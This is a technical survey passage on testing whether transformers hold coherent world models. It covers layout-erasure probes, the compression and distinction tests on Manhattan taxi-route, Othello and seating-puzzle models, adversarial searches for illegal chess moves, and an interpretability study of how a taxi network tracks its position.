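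To test whether the models used the layout, Matsutani and colleagues erased it:

1. They trained a linear probe to read the layout and removed the probe's directions from the activations for the walk.
2. They trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the removal, 20 times in all.
3. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell.
4. For comparison, they removed equally large components along random directions unrelated to the probe's.

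The table shows the typical fall in the probability of the correct answer for the smallest Qwen3 model on the 4×4 grid, converted from average log probabilities:

| What they erased | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | 11% | 10% |
| Random directions | 20% | 5% |

Matsutani and colleagues compared three Qwen3 models on five layouts. Erasing the layout did less damage than erasing random directions when there were no demonstrations, but twice as much when there were. Adding demonstrations increased the effect of erasing the layout, relative to the random erasures, in all 15 combinations of model and layout, and the increase was statistically significant in 12.

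This is evidence that the models rely on the layout more when given demonstrations, but the effect is modest. In seven of the 15 cases, erasing the layout did less damage with demonstrations than without them. The relative increase came from the random erasures, which did less damage with demonstrations in every case. However, the method may underestimate how much the models use the layout, because the erasure was incomplete. After 20 rounds of erasure, a new probe in the middle layer still scored 0.68.

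Elimination is a bigger problem, because the Qwen3 models did almost as well when Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the question, which destroys the information about neighbours. Most of these models' improvement therefore doesn't require the layout. Shuffling clearly lowered the closed models' accuracy. When their answers on the 4×4 grid were among the three remaining words, the closed models were also right much more often than the one-third expected from guessing. The best evidence that demonstrations lead models to use the layout comes from models whose activations outside researchers can't examine.

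Demonstrations also helped open models solve visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, choose actions on websites, and predict legal Othello moves. Matsutani and colleagues did no erasing in these tasks, and demonstrations show a model what kind of answer to give, so the higher scores don't show that the models made more use of an internal representation.

### By-product or unused knowledge

An inert layout may be only a side effect of predicting the next word. Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that Llama can solve Park and colleagues' original task by copying earlier words. An induction circuit does this with two kinds of attention heads. Previous-token heads add information about each word to the position after it. When a word comes up again, induction heads use this information to find the word that followed it before,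 and predict that word. This works because in a random walk, any word that followed "fork" before is a valid neighbour of "fork".

Previous-token heads could also produce the shape of the grid. They mix each word's activations with those of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's vector becomes its own original vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors. In the four-word ring, let L, F, C and S be the original vectors for "lamp", "fork", "cloud" and "shoe", each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Mixing gives

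lamp = L + ½F + ½S

fork = F + ½L + ½C

cloud = C + ½F + ½S

The difference between "lamp" and "fork" is ½L − ½F − ½C + ½S, with a squared length of 1, and the difference between "lamp" and "cloud" is L − C, with a squared length of 2. These distances match those in the square that the probe read earlier, although the calculation only adds neighbouring words. When Arditi mixed 16 random vectors in the same way, they formed a clear grid.

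An experiment that switched off attention heads in Llama supports this account. Normally, the model gave about 90% of its probability to valid neighbours. Without the 32 strongest induction heads, that share fell to about 40%, although the activations still formed a grid, so an intact grid was not enough for good predictions. Without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, the share fell to about 30% and the grid broke up. Switching off 32 other heads at random left it at about 85%.

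Arditi notes that mixing can't be the whole explanation, because previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt but the grid appears only after many words. Park and colleagues' edits also suggest that the layout has some effect. They changed the latest word's activations along the plot's two directions to match another word's position. After the edit, the model's top prediction on the grid was a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without it. Copying might explain part of this too, because if an edit makes "fork" resemble "cloud", later induction heads may copy what followed "cloud".

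Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama both copies from the prompt and represents the structure. They mixed walks over a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both layouts in the activations, along separate directions. They also gave the model a ring walk and added to its activations the average difference between those on grid walks and those on ring walks. This moved its predictions about 45% of the way towards those for the grid, while random vectors had almost no effect. The edit worked less well for pairs of neighbours that the prompt had not shown, as expected if the model also relies on copying.

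The other explanation is that the layout is real knowledge that the model doesn't use on most prompts. This is compatible with Arditi's account of where the layout comes from, because a model could still use a side effect of one task in another. Copying explains most of Llama's next-word predictions, but it can't explain the closed models' success with the two-cell rule, since the correct answer is never a neighbour of the word in the question.

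But success with this rule doesn't require a map either. A model could look up a word's neighbours in the walk and then their neighbours, much as CodeLlama seems to search a text for the contents of a box. On a grid, this leaves several candidates, and the model would still have to work out which lies in the right direction. A better test would move a word to another place in the layout while a model applies the two-cell rule, and check whether its answer changes to fit the new position. Park and colleagues moved words only in the next-word task, and Matsutani and colleagues erased the layout without moving anything in it.

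## Testing coherence from outputs alone

Researchers can test whether a network is coherent without looking at its activations. They give it two histories that lead to the same state, or to different states, and compare what it predicts next.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into two tests for any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They applied the tests to taxi routes, Othello and seating puzzles, and found networks that passed the usual checks but had world models that were far from coherent.

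### Recovering a finite automaton

A finite automaton is a list of states with a table that gives the next state for every combination of a current state and a token. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an automaton that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s. It needs only two states, "even" and "odd". Each 1 switches the state, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. After 10110 the state is "odd", and one more 1 returns it to "even". The automaton keeps no other information about the string it has read, because nothing else about that string affects later states.

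In a board game, the tokens are moves and the states are positions. An illegal move leads to a special "reject" state that has no way out, and a sequence is valid if it never gets there. Vafa and colleagues define recovery of the automaton as follows. For every valid state, and for every history that leads to it,

continuations the network accepts after the history = continuations that are valid from the state

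A network gives almost every token a nonzero probability, so defining which continuations it accepts requires a threshold. In the main experiments, the network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network recovers the automaton if and only if, after every valid history, it accepts all the legal next tokens and no others. The proof only covers perfect networks, so it doesn't justify the usual test, which checks whether a network's next move is legal. A network can be almost perfect at predicting legal moves and still encode nothing about the state.

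Their example is a variant of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. If the board has 1,000 rows, columns hardly ever fill up before the end. A "network" that gives each column a probability of one in seven, whatever the board looks like, therefore makes a legal next move in more than 99% of states.

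### The boundary between two states

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a late-1950s result about automata, suggests a better test. It implies that for any two states in the smallest automaton for a set of sequences, at least one continuation is valid from one state but not the other. That continuation may be long. For one pair of boards in the Connect Four variant, the shortest continuation that separates them has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

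Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are valid from both states the interior. The boundary consists of the continuations that are valid from the first state but not from the second, each ending at the first move that is invalid from the second state.

A smaller, invented game has two columns, L and R, with room for three discs each:

| History | Discs in L and R | Moves still available |
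|---|---|---|
| L, R | 1 and 1 | two in L, two in R |
| R, L | 1 and 1 | two in L, two in R |
| L, L | 2 and 0 | one in L, three in R |

Both columns are open in all three cases, so a test of the next move can't distinguish them. The boundary between "L, R" and "L, L" contains six continuations: LL, LRL, RLL, LRRL, RLRL and RRLL. Each continuation ends by adding its second disc to L, which fits after "L, R" but not after "L, L".

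The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as "L, R" and "R, L". The network passes if it accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states, such as "L, R" and "L, L", and has two scores:

- Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network gets right, by accepting the continuation after the first history and rejecting it after the second.
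- Precision is the share of the network's own boundary that really does separate the two states.

The uniform guesser accepts everything after every history, so it passes the compression test, but its recall is zero. A network that forgot the first move of every game would fail both tests. After "L, R" it would remember only the disc in R and accept LLL, which it would reject after "R, L". It would also reject LLL after "L, L". Using LLL to distinguish "L, R" from "L, L" would lower its precision, because the real game doesn't allow LLL after either history.

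### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues built a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street connections. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns in compass directions, such as N or SW. The state is the current intersection together with the destination, so the automaton has about 21 million states. They made three sets of training rides:

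- 2.9 million shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides from 2014.
- 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after adding random distances to the streets to imitate traffic.
- 91 million random walks, which chose each turn at random.

They trained two networks on each set, one with 89 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and kept the better one. The smaller network did better on the shortest routes, and the larger one did better on the other two sets.

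The networks seemed to have learned the map. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network really were the shortest. A linear probe on the last layer could usually read the current intersection. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training rides | Legal next turn | Intersection probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
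|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly, but it failed half of the compression tests, which check whether it treats two routes to the same state alike. When the continuation was limited to a single turn, it passed every compression test, so its failures appeared only in longer continuations.

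The two shortest-route networks did badly on both tests. Their training data may explain part of this. A legal turn that leads away from the destination never appears in a shortest route, so a network that predicts such routes well should give it almost no probability. The tests count this as rejecting a legal turn. The test histories were also random walks, unlike any route in these two networks' training data.

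### How strict the scores are

For each pair of histories in the compression test, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations after the first history. The pair failed if even one turn in one continuation fell below the threshold after the second history. If continuations failed independently, a failure rate of 2.3% per continuation would be enough to produce the random-walk network's score of 0.50.

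Rare, independent failures can't explain the result for the shortest-route network. They would have reduced its score from 0.14 with 10 continuations to about 0.003 with 30, but the score with 30 was 0.10. For most pairs, the network's outputs must therefore be inconsistent on many continuations.

The threshold matters more. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other counts as a disagreement, although the two predictions are almost identical. The table shows how the random-walk network's scores change with the threshold, in a smaller run of the tests:

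| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low threshold, the network accepts nearly everything and resembles the uniform guesser. Vafa and colleagues point out that no threshold makes any of their networks coherent, but at 0.01% the random-walk network comes much closer than its headline score suggests. At the same threshold, the shortest-route network scored only 0.36 for compression and 0.29 on both distinction measures. The ranking of the networks therefore looks reliable, but the figure of 0.50 depends a lot on an arbitrary choice of threshold.

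### Drawing the map that the routes imply

To see what the errors look like, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw a map on which a network's routes would be correct. They sampled routes for 6,400 random pairs of starting points and destinations. A program placed the intersections at their true locations and followed each route. It drew the real streets the route used, and at each impossible turn it added the false street that let the most later turns fit. It also limited the length of false streets and the number of streets at each intersection.

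The map for the random-walk network contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and many that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. When limited to four streets per intersection and false streets of up to half a mile, the program could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto the map.

A network with a correct map might still make an occasional slip, and the program would turn each slip into a false street. To test whether this explained the false streets, Vafa and colleagues randomly changed turns in correct routes, matching the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. This rules out randomly spread errors as the explanation, but not errors that happen mostly in certain difficult situations.

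Many of the random pairs were unlike those in training, and for these the share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80%. But the maps were also wrong when the pairs came from the training distribution.

### Detours

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the incoherence matters in practice. As a network generated a route, they sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one. In the adversarial version, this was the legal turn that the network considered least likely. They always left a way to reach the destination in fewer than 100 moves. The table shows the share of routes that were valid:

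| Chance of an adversarial detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest routes average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of them would include at least one. About a third of the routes failed, so a single detour was usually enough to make the shortest-route network produce an impossible route, even though it had been trained on millions of routes through the same streets.

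The random-walk network was much more robust. Vafa and colleagues argue that the agreement between the detour results and their coherence scores supports the new tests. This support is limited because there are only three networks, and they also differ in size and amount of training data.

In a later study, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained more transformers on the same random walks. They went through the data six times instead of once because performance was still improving after the first pass. They compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that predict several tokens ahead and with their own method, NextLat. NextLat also trains the network to predict its next final-layer activations from the current ones and the next token. This should encourage the network to keep everything it needs in one compact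 state that it can update turn by turn.

| Training method | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes with random detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens (MTP) | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several tokens (JTP) | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

The ordinary network did better than the one in the original study, which scored 0.50 for compression and 74% with random detours. Some of the original incoherence may therefore have come from too little training. NextLat had the best scores, and its reconstructed map contained only scattered, mostly local errors, but it still failed more than a quarter of the compression tests.

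These results also show that a low compression score doesn't reliably predict that a network will break down when something unexpected happens. The JTP network's compression score was half that of the ordinary network, yet it handled detours slightly better. MTP and NextLat handled detours equally well, though their compression scores differed.

### Othello, from experts and at random

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two original Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games:

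| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with random detours at 10% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Without detours, both networks completed every game legally, so a simple check of legal moves would have missed the difference.

The championship network learned from far fewer games, and because it learned to predict good moves, it is likely to reject legal but bad ones. Earlier moves can also legitimately affect the network's predictions. Karvonen's chess network estimated the players' skill from their moves, and an Othello network could do something similar. If two games reach the same position but one was played by weaker players, even an ideal predictor would predict different next moves. The compression test would count this as a failure, although the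 network would be right about both the board and the players.

In the random games, the history contains no such information, and the second network nearly recovered the automaton. This fits the evidence from editing its board. It also shows that a network can behave coherently even if, as the student researchers suspected, it computes the disc colours with many unreliable local rules, provided the rules correct each other well enough.

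The compression result is probably weak evidence about positions late in the game. Vafa and colleagues found pairs of histories by looking for boards that came up in at least two of 1,000 random games, and random games seldom reach the same board after the first few moves. But the continuations ran to the end of the game, so the network had to stay consistent long after the two histories reached the same board.

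### Seating puzzles for language models

To test general language models, Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about three people and three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that fit all the statements so far. For example, "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave only one arrangement, and "C is in seat 3" and "A is in seat 1" leave the same one. A coherent model should therefore accept the same further statements in both cases. It should reject "B is two seats away from C", because B and C sit next to each other.

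The researchers couldn't get token probabilities from all the models, so they asked each model whether a further statement was possible and let it reason step by step. Some of the results:

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
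| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements determined the whole arrangement, but scored only 0.21 for compression. According to the paper's text, no model scored above 40% for compression, but its table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B).

This scoring also makes the models look worse than their individual answers do. A model failed a state if it judged any of five further statements differently after the two lists. If GPT-4 had judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, it would have scored 0.21. A 16% error rate is still surprisingly high for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements, but it could come from either ordinary reasoning mistakes or an incoherent picture of the seats.

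All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are of historical interest and don't show how current models would do.

### Consistency without a known world

Most topics people discuss with language models have no list of states to check against, but researchers can still test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme. In a separate query, they showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was an example of the concept. Incoherence scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64 across models, concepts and subject areas, where 0 means no contradictions. Even the worst scores were better than random.

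This test doesn't need an automaton, but it measures less. A model with a consistent misunderstanding of slant rhyme would pass. But a contradiction shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, so the test can reveal a problem even without an answer key.

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) applies the logic of compression and distinction to what users want. If two prompts express the same intention in different words, the model's responses should follow the same distribution, and if the intentions differ, the responses should differ measurably. Deciding which prompts express the same intention is difficult because no program can settle it the way one can check whether two routes in Manhattan end at the same corner.

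Researchers have also moved the two tests inside the network. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares the sets of neurons that two prompts activate, in a transformer that writes out its intermediate steps. The compression score for two prompts that lead to the same state is

compression = neurons active for both / neurons active for either

and the distinction score for prompts that lead to different states is 1 minus the same fraction. If one prompt activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 and the other activates 2, 3 and 4, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. By this measure the transformer did recover the automaton for its task. The result doesn't contradict the failures in Manhattan, since the network, the task and the measure are all different.

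### Searching for an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity built on the same line of work when they forced chess networks into illegal moves. They objected to the probability threshold, so their method uses only the network's top prediction. It also doesn't require a finite automaton, only a way to check whether a continuation is valid.

In return, they test for less than recovery does. A sound network has to name only one legal move after each valid history, whereas recovery requires it to accept every legal move. Balogh and Jelasity chose this weaker standard partly because a 1967 theoretical result showed that no method can always learn the exact set of valid sequences from valid examples alone, even when a finite automaton could describe the set. But learning to produce only valid sequences is possible, at least in theory.

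Each test starts with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the network's training games. The adversary then takes over as White. The strongest attack steers the network towards a probable illegal reply. Another attack imitates the adversarial detours in Manhattan by always choosing the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

The detour attack was weak. It succeeded 51.6% of the time against the standard network trained on 10 million random games, compared with 67.3% for random moves and 97.2% for the strongest attack. Surviving the detour attack is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the rules, because a search aimed directly at illegal replies can find many more failures.

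In about half of the strongest attack's games against this network, the network wrongly predicted that the game had ended. It predicted an illegal move in 44.5% of games. Many networks also became unreliable abruptly after 150 moves, the maximum length of a training game. The way chess pieces move doesn't depend on how many moves have been played, so this is a serious flaw in a model of chess, but it isn't a mistake about where the pieces are.

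At first, the network trained on 16 million human games seemed much more robust. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was because it predicts good moves and so tends to steer the game towards familiar positions. They therefore replaced the openings from its training games with random legal moves. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, in per cent:

| Opening | Random moves | Detour attack | Strongest attack |
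|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | 10.7 | about 6.7 | about 38.5 |
| 20 random moves | 24.4 | 16.5 | 66.7 |
| 40 random moves | 36.0 | 27.0 | 78.5 |
| 60 random moves | 49.5 | 37.4 | 86.4 |

After 60 random moves, even an opponent playing at random led the network into an error in half of the games. The rules of chess don't change in unusual positions, so a network that had learned the general rules should not have become so much worse. As with the shortest-route network in Manhattan, a narrow range of training data seems to have hidden how little the network had learned about positions outside that range.

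Balogh and Jelasity found the same pattern when they trained another 24 networks with the LLaMA architecture instead of GPT-2's. With openings from training games, the strongest attack succeeded 65.9% of the time against the LLaMA network trained on the human games.

### What outputs cannot identify

A network can pass all these tests without keeping a map or a board. It might search the whole history each time it predicts a move, as CodeLlama seems to do with the contents of boxes. If the search always found the right answer, the outputs would be coherent.

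A failure is just as ambiguous. A network that predicts an impossible turn may have learned a wrong map, or it may have learned the right map but lost track of where it is. Both networks could produce the same invalid routes, and a program that reconstructs a map from those routes would then draw the same tangled one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, therefore looked inside the random-walk network. In all 146 pairs of histories they examined, they could decode the correct shared intersection after both histories, even though 94 of the pairs had failed the compression test.

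## What inspection of the taxi model found

In a September 2026 preprint, Beckmann and colleagues examined the 1.5-billion-parameter network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks through Manhattan. They conclude that the network contains an accurate street map and uses it to navigate, and that it makes impossible turns because it sometimes fails to track its position on the map.

### Reading the map

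Beckmann and colleagues estimated how the network represents each intersection by averaging the network's activations from many points in training rides where the taxi was at that intersection. They then subtracted the average over all intersections, which left one direction for each. To decode the taxi's position in a new ride, they chose the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. This involves less fitting than training a linear probe.

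At layer 18 of 48, the method found the right intersection at 99.7% of the points in 4,000 new rides. Busy intersections count more in that figure, so the researchers also scored each intersection separately. The method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

The directions also reflect geography. A linear probe trained on 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest with an R² of 0.988. The probe still reached about 0.5 on a network with random weights, probably because rides that pass through neighbouring intersections tend to have similar starting points and destinations.

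A map also has to show where the streets lead, so Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass moves to predict the direction of the intersection the move would reach. They left a quarter of the intersections out of training as starting points and tested the probes on those. The probes identified the correct next intersection for 89.2% of 113,998 legal combinations of a ride state and a move, including moves the taxi didn't make.

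These probes learned from the real map, so part of the answer may come from them rather than from the network. A rough rule that "north" shifts the activations in a certain way could work at many intersections the probe has never seen. In a second test, the network had to work out where a move leads without help from a probe's learned rule. The researchers inserted one intersection's direction into a short prompt, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most at the next token. The correct intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

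The second test is less reliable on other networks. In a smaller random-walk network, the correct intersection was among the top five for only 39.7% of streets, although the probes found it 81.9% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the artificial prompt is too unlike a real ride. They treat a high score as evidence that a network represents streets, but don't treat a low score as evidence against it.

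### Moving the taxi inside the network

To test whether the network uses its position, Beckmann and colleagues edited it, in what they call teleportation. Suppose that a goal lies one block north of intersection X and one block east of intersection T. The test has four steps:

1. The researchers give the network a starting point, the goal and a single move that takes the taxi to X. The correct next move is north.
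2. At the token for that move, they subtract the direction for X from the layer-11 activations and add the direction for T: h′ = h − 1.5 u(X) + 1.5 u(T).
3. They let the remaining layers run without further changes.
4. They look at the network's top prediction. If it is still north, the edit has failed. If it is east, the network is choosing a move as if the taxi were at T.

In 200 scenes of this kind, the edit produced the move that fits T 93% of the time. The model never made that move without an edit, and made it 8% of the time when the edit used the directions of random intersections. The researchers had chosen the edit's strength, 1.5, using the same 200 scenes. At a strength of 1, which matches the difference between the two averages, the edit worked 76.5% of the time. They also applied the stronger edit to all 24,877 suitable scenes, and it worked more than half the time for 94.0%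 of the 4,202 intersections they could test.

General damage can't explain these results, because the correct answer depends on both the new position and the goal. However, the test covers only a single move next to the goal, and longer journeys require more than a position.

### Keeping track of position and direction

CodeLlama seems to search a text for a box's contents when it needs them. The taxi network instead records a position at every move and works out the current position from its recent records, not from the list of turns.

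Beckmann and colleagues tested this on rides of 27 to 34 moves. When they erased the position information from all earlier moves, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Accuracy was 60.0% when they kept the position information from only the most recent of those moves, 91.7% when they kept it from six, and 99.2% when they kept it from 20. Erasing information about the earlier turns only reduced accuracy to 99.0%.

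To choose between legal moves, the network also represents the direction of the goal. The researchers sorted ride states into 16 groups by the compass bearing from the taxi to the goal. With μ for a group's average activations and θ for its bearing, they calculated two directions:

v₁ = Σ μ cos θ

v₂ = Σ μ sin θ

Together these define a plane, and the angle of the activations within it gives the bearing. The researchers call this the goal compass. On new rides, its median error was 18.1°.

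Setting the compass to a chosen bearing made the network travel in that direction. After up to 12 moves, the taxi's overall course was off by a median of 18.1°, which happens to match the decoding error. The experiment allowed only legal moves, and the best possible route would have been off by about 1°.

Removing the compass had a very different effect from erasing positions. The table shows how often the taxi reached its goal, in per cent:

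| Shortest distance to the goal, in moves | With the compass | Without the compass |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 100 | 68 |
| 7–11 | 100 | 54 |
| 12–17 | 99 | 38 |
| 18–32 | 94 | 23 |

With the compass removed, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal. The taxi kept to real streets but wandered instead of heading for the goal. Removing a random plane of the same size made almost no difference. Finding legal moves and heading for the goal therefore depend on largely separate parts of the network's computation.

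### How the network loses its place

Vafa and colleagues drew their tangled map from rides between random pairs of intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated these rides, the model reached the destination for 81% of pairs, but 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. They attribute most of these illegal moves to superposition.

The network has a direction for each of 4,516 intersections, and 90% of the variation in these directions lies in 244 dimensions, so they have to overlap. Each direction is on average 48° from its nearest neighbour, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90° apart. A signal for the right intersection therefore also partly activates others.

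Let s be the strength of the signal for the right intersection, θ the angle to a wrong one, and n the noise along the wrong direction. The wrong intersection appears stronger when

s cos θ + n > s

which is the same as n > s(1 − cos θ). At 48°, cos θ is about 0.67. With a signal of 450, roughly the normal level, the noise has to exceed about 150. With a signal of 170, which is typical of the worst failures, about 56 is enough. Noise of 50 to 60 is ordinary, and since thousands of directions compete, a few will often receive much more.

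The signal tends to weaken when the goal is far away. It normally gets stronger as a ride goes on, but it drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. This combination makes up only 0.1% of states in ordinary rides, which typically start nine moves from their goal, but 5.4% of states in rides between the random pairs, which are typically 32 moves apart. The combination accounts for 57.4% of the rides that go off the map.

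The researchers sorted 1,681 illegal moves by what the activations showed just before them. They then cleared the noise by removing everything from the position dimensions except the signal for the right intersection:

| State before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves | Reduction in illegal probability after clearing noise |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with a similar direction is strongest | 25% | 80% |
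| The right intersection is strongest, but others promote illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| A wrong intersection with a very different direction is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to stop the ride is also active | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining 6% were due to chance. The researchers sampled each move from the network's predicted probabilities, so they occasionally drew an illegal move with a predicted probability below 0.1%.

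Clearing the noise requires knowing the taxi's true position, so the edit gives the network information that it had partly lost. But Beckmann and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They weakened the signal and added noise in states where the network had the right position, and the network then made illegal moves. The two experiments are good evidence that a poor position signal causes the failures.

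They don't explain why the signal is poor. Changing the destination from a near one to a far one weakened it in 86.5% of cases, even though the taxi's route and position stayed the same. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the network learned this adjustment in training but don't know what purpose it serves.

### Confusing intersections with the same exits

Many position errors don't immediately lead to an illegal move. Suppose two corners in different parts of Manhattan both allow only north and east. If the network confuses them, any move it treats as legal will still be legal. But if it confuses one of them with a corner that allows only south and west, its next move will probably be impossible.

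The network's directions make the harmless kind of confusion more likely. Manhattan's intersections fall into 104 groups, each with its own set of legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the intersection's direction is more similar to the average for its own group than to the average for any other group. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, after "affordance", the psychological term for an action that a situation allows. Nearby intersections also have somewhat similar directions, but this effect is weaker.

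When the network recovered from an error, the wrong intersection typically allowed all the same moves as the right one. The two intersections typically shared only a third of their moves when the error led to an illegal move through a similar direction. After a harmless error, the network can use its earlier position records to work out where it is. It recovered within five moves from 67.8% of all position errors, including those that led to an illegal move.

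The protection only helps keep the next move legal. If the network has tracked the taxi to the wrong corner, it can still choose a legal move that takes the taxi away from its goal, and its later estimates of the taxi's location may also be wrong.

The grouping probably didn't arise because it protects the network. Beckmann and colleagues retrained a smaller random-walk network and examined it at several stages. After 3,000 of 300,000 training steps, they could read the complete set of legal moves for 98% of intersections but could reliably decode the identity of only 21.8%, so the network had learned which moves were legal at most intersections before it learned to tell those intersections apart. By the end of training, they could reliably decode 99.6%, and the grouping had only partly loosened. They suggest that the grouping may have persisted partly because it protects the network, but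 they haven't tested this.

### Telling the network where it is

If the network fails because it loses its place, constantly reminding it should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the correct intersection at layer 11 after every move, and repeated the tests that the network had done badly on:

| Test | Without the reminder | With the reminder | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
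| Rides between random pairs without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Rides completed despite adversarial detours at 75% of moves | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

(Vafa and colleagues had measured 51% on the detour test, with a standard error of five percentage points.)

Adding the correct position at every step only partly repaired the network, which still failed more than a quarter of the detour rides and almost a third of the compression tests. The reminder doesn't remove the noise, so some of the remaining failures may have the same cause, but others may not, since a taxi can also fail the detour test by stopping in the wrong place. In a larger run without the reminder, 10.7% of rides stopped in the wrong place and 25.6% ended in an illegal move.

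Distance to the goal can also explain the low compression score, even if the network represents two routes as ending at the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues took 60 pairs of 12-move routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection, and changed only the goal. With a goal one to four moves away, the network scored 0.983. With a goal more than 60 moves away, it scored 0.167, although the researchers could still decode the correct shared intersection after both routes.

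When the goal is distant, the continuations are long, so the network is more likely to get lost, and a single disagreement fails the test. The score therefore depends heavily on what happens after the two routes meet. It can also be misleadingly high. After only 200 training steps, just 1.8% of the smaller network's rides stayed on real streets, but it still scored 0.404 because its predictions after the two routes were often wrong in similar ways.

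### Training a network to predict its next state

Ordinary next-token training does little to make a transformer gather everything it needs into one up-to-date state, because its attention heads can always go back to earlier tokens. Teoh and colleagues addressed this with a training method called next-latent prediction (NextLat), in which a small additional network has to predict the next final-layer activations from only the current ones, h, and the next move. Any other information about the ride that this prediction requires must therefore be in h.

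If this works perfectly, h contains everything about the past that matters for predicting the rest of the ride. One can get the next move's probabilities from h, choose a move, calculate the next h, and repeat until the ride ends, without going back to the earlier moves. Teoh and colleagues prove this and call such an h a belief state. But the proof doesn't guarantee a compact map, because a complete record of the ride would also be a belief state. Two routes to the same corner could then produce different activations.

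In practice, the method did make the final-layer activations more compact. By one measure of how many dimensions they effectively use, the number fell from 160 with ordinary training to 53. The gains in behaviour that Teoh and colleagues reported were smaller when Beckmann and colleagues ran the tests with Vafa and colleagues' original code and adversarial detours. The table compares the two kinds of training:

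| Measure | Next token only | NextLat |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Correct next intersection, unseen starting points | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Moves at which a wrong intersection was strongest | 0.56% | 0.24% |
| Compression | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Rides completed despite detours | 77.5% | 78.5% |

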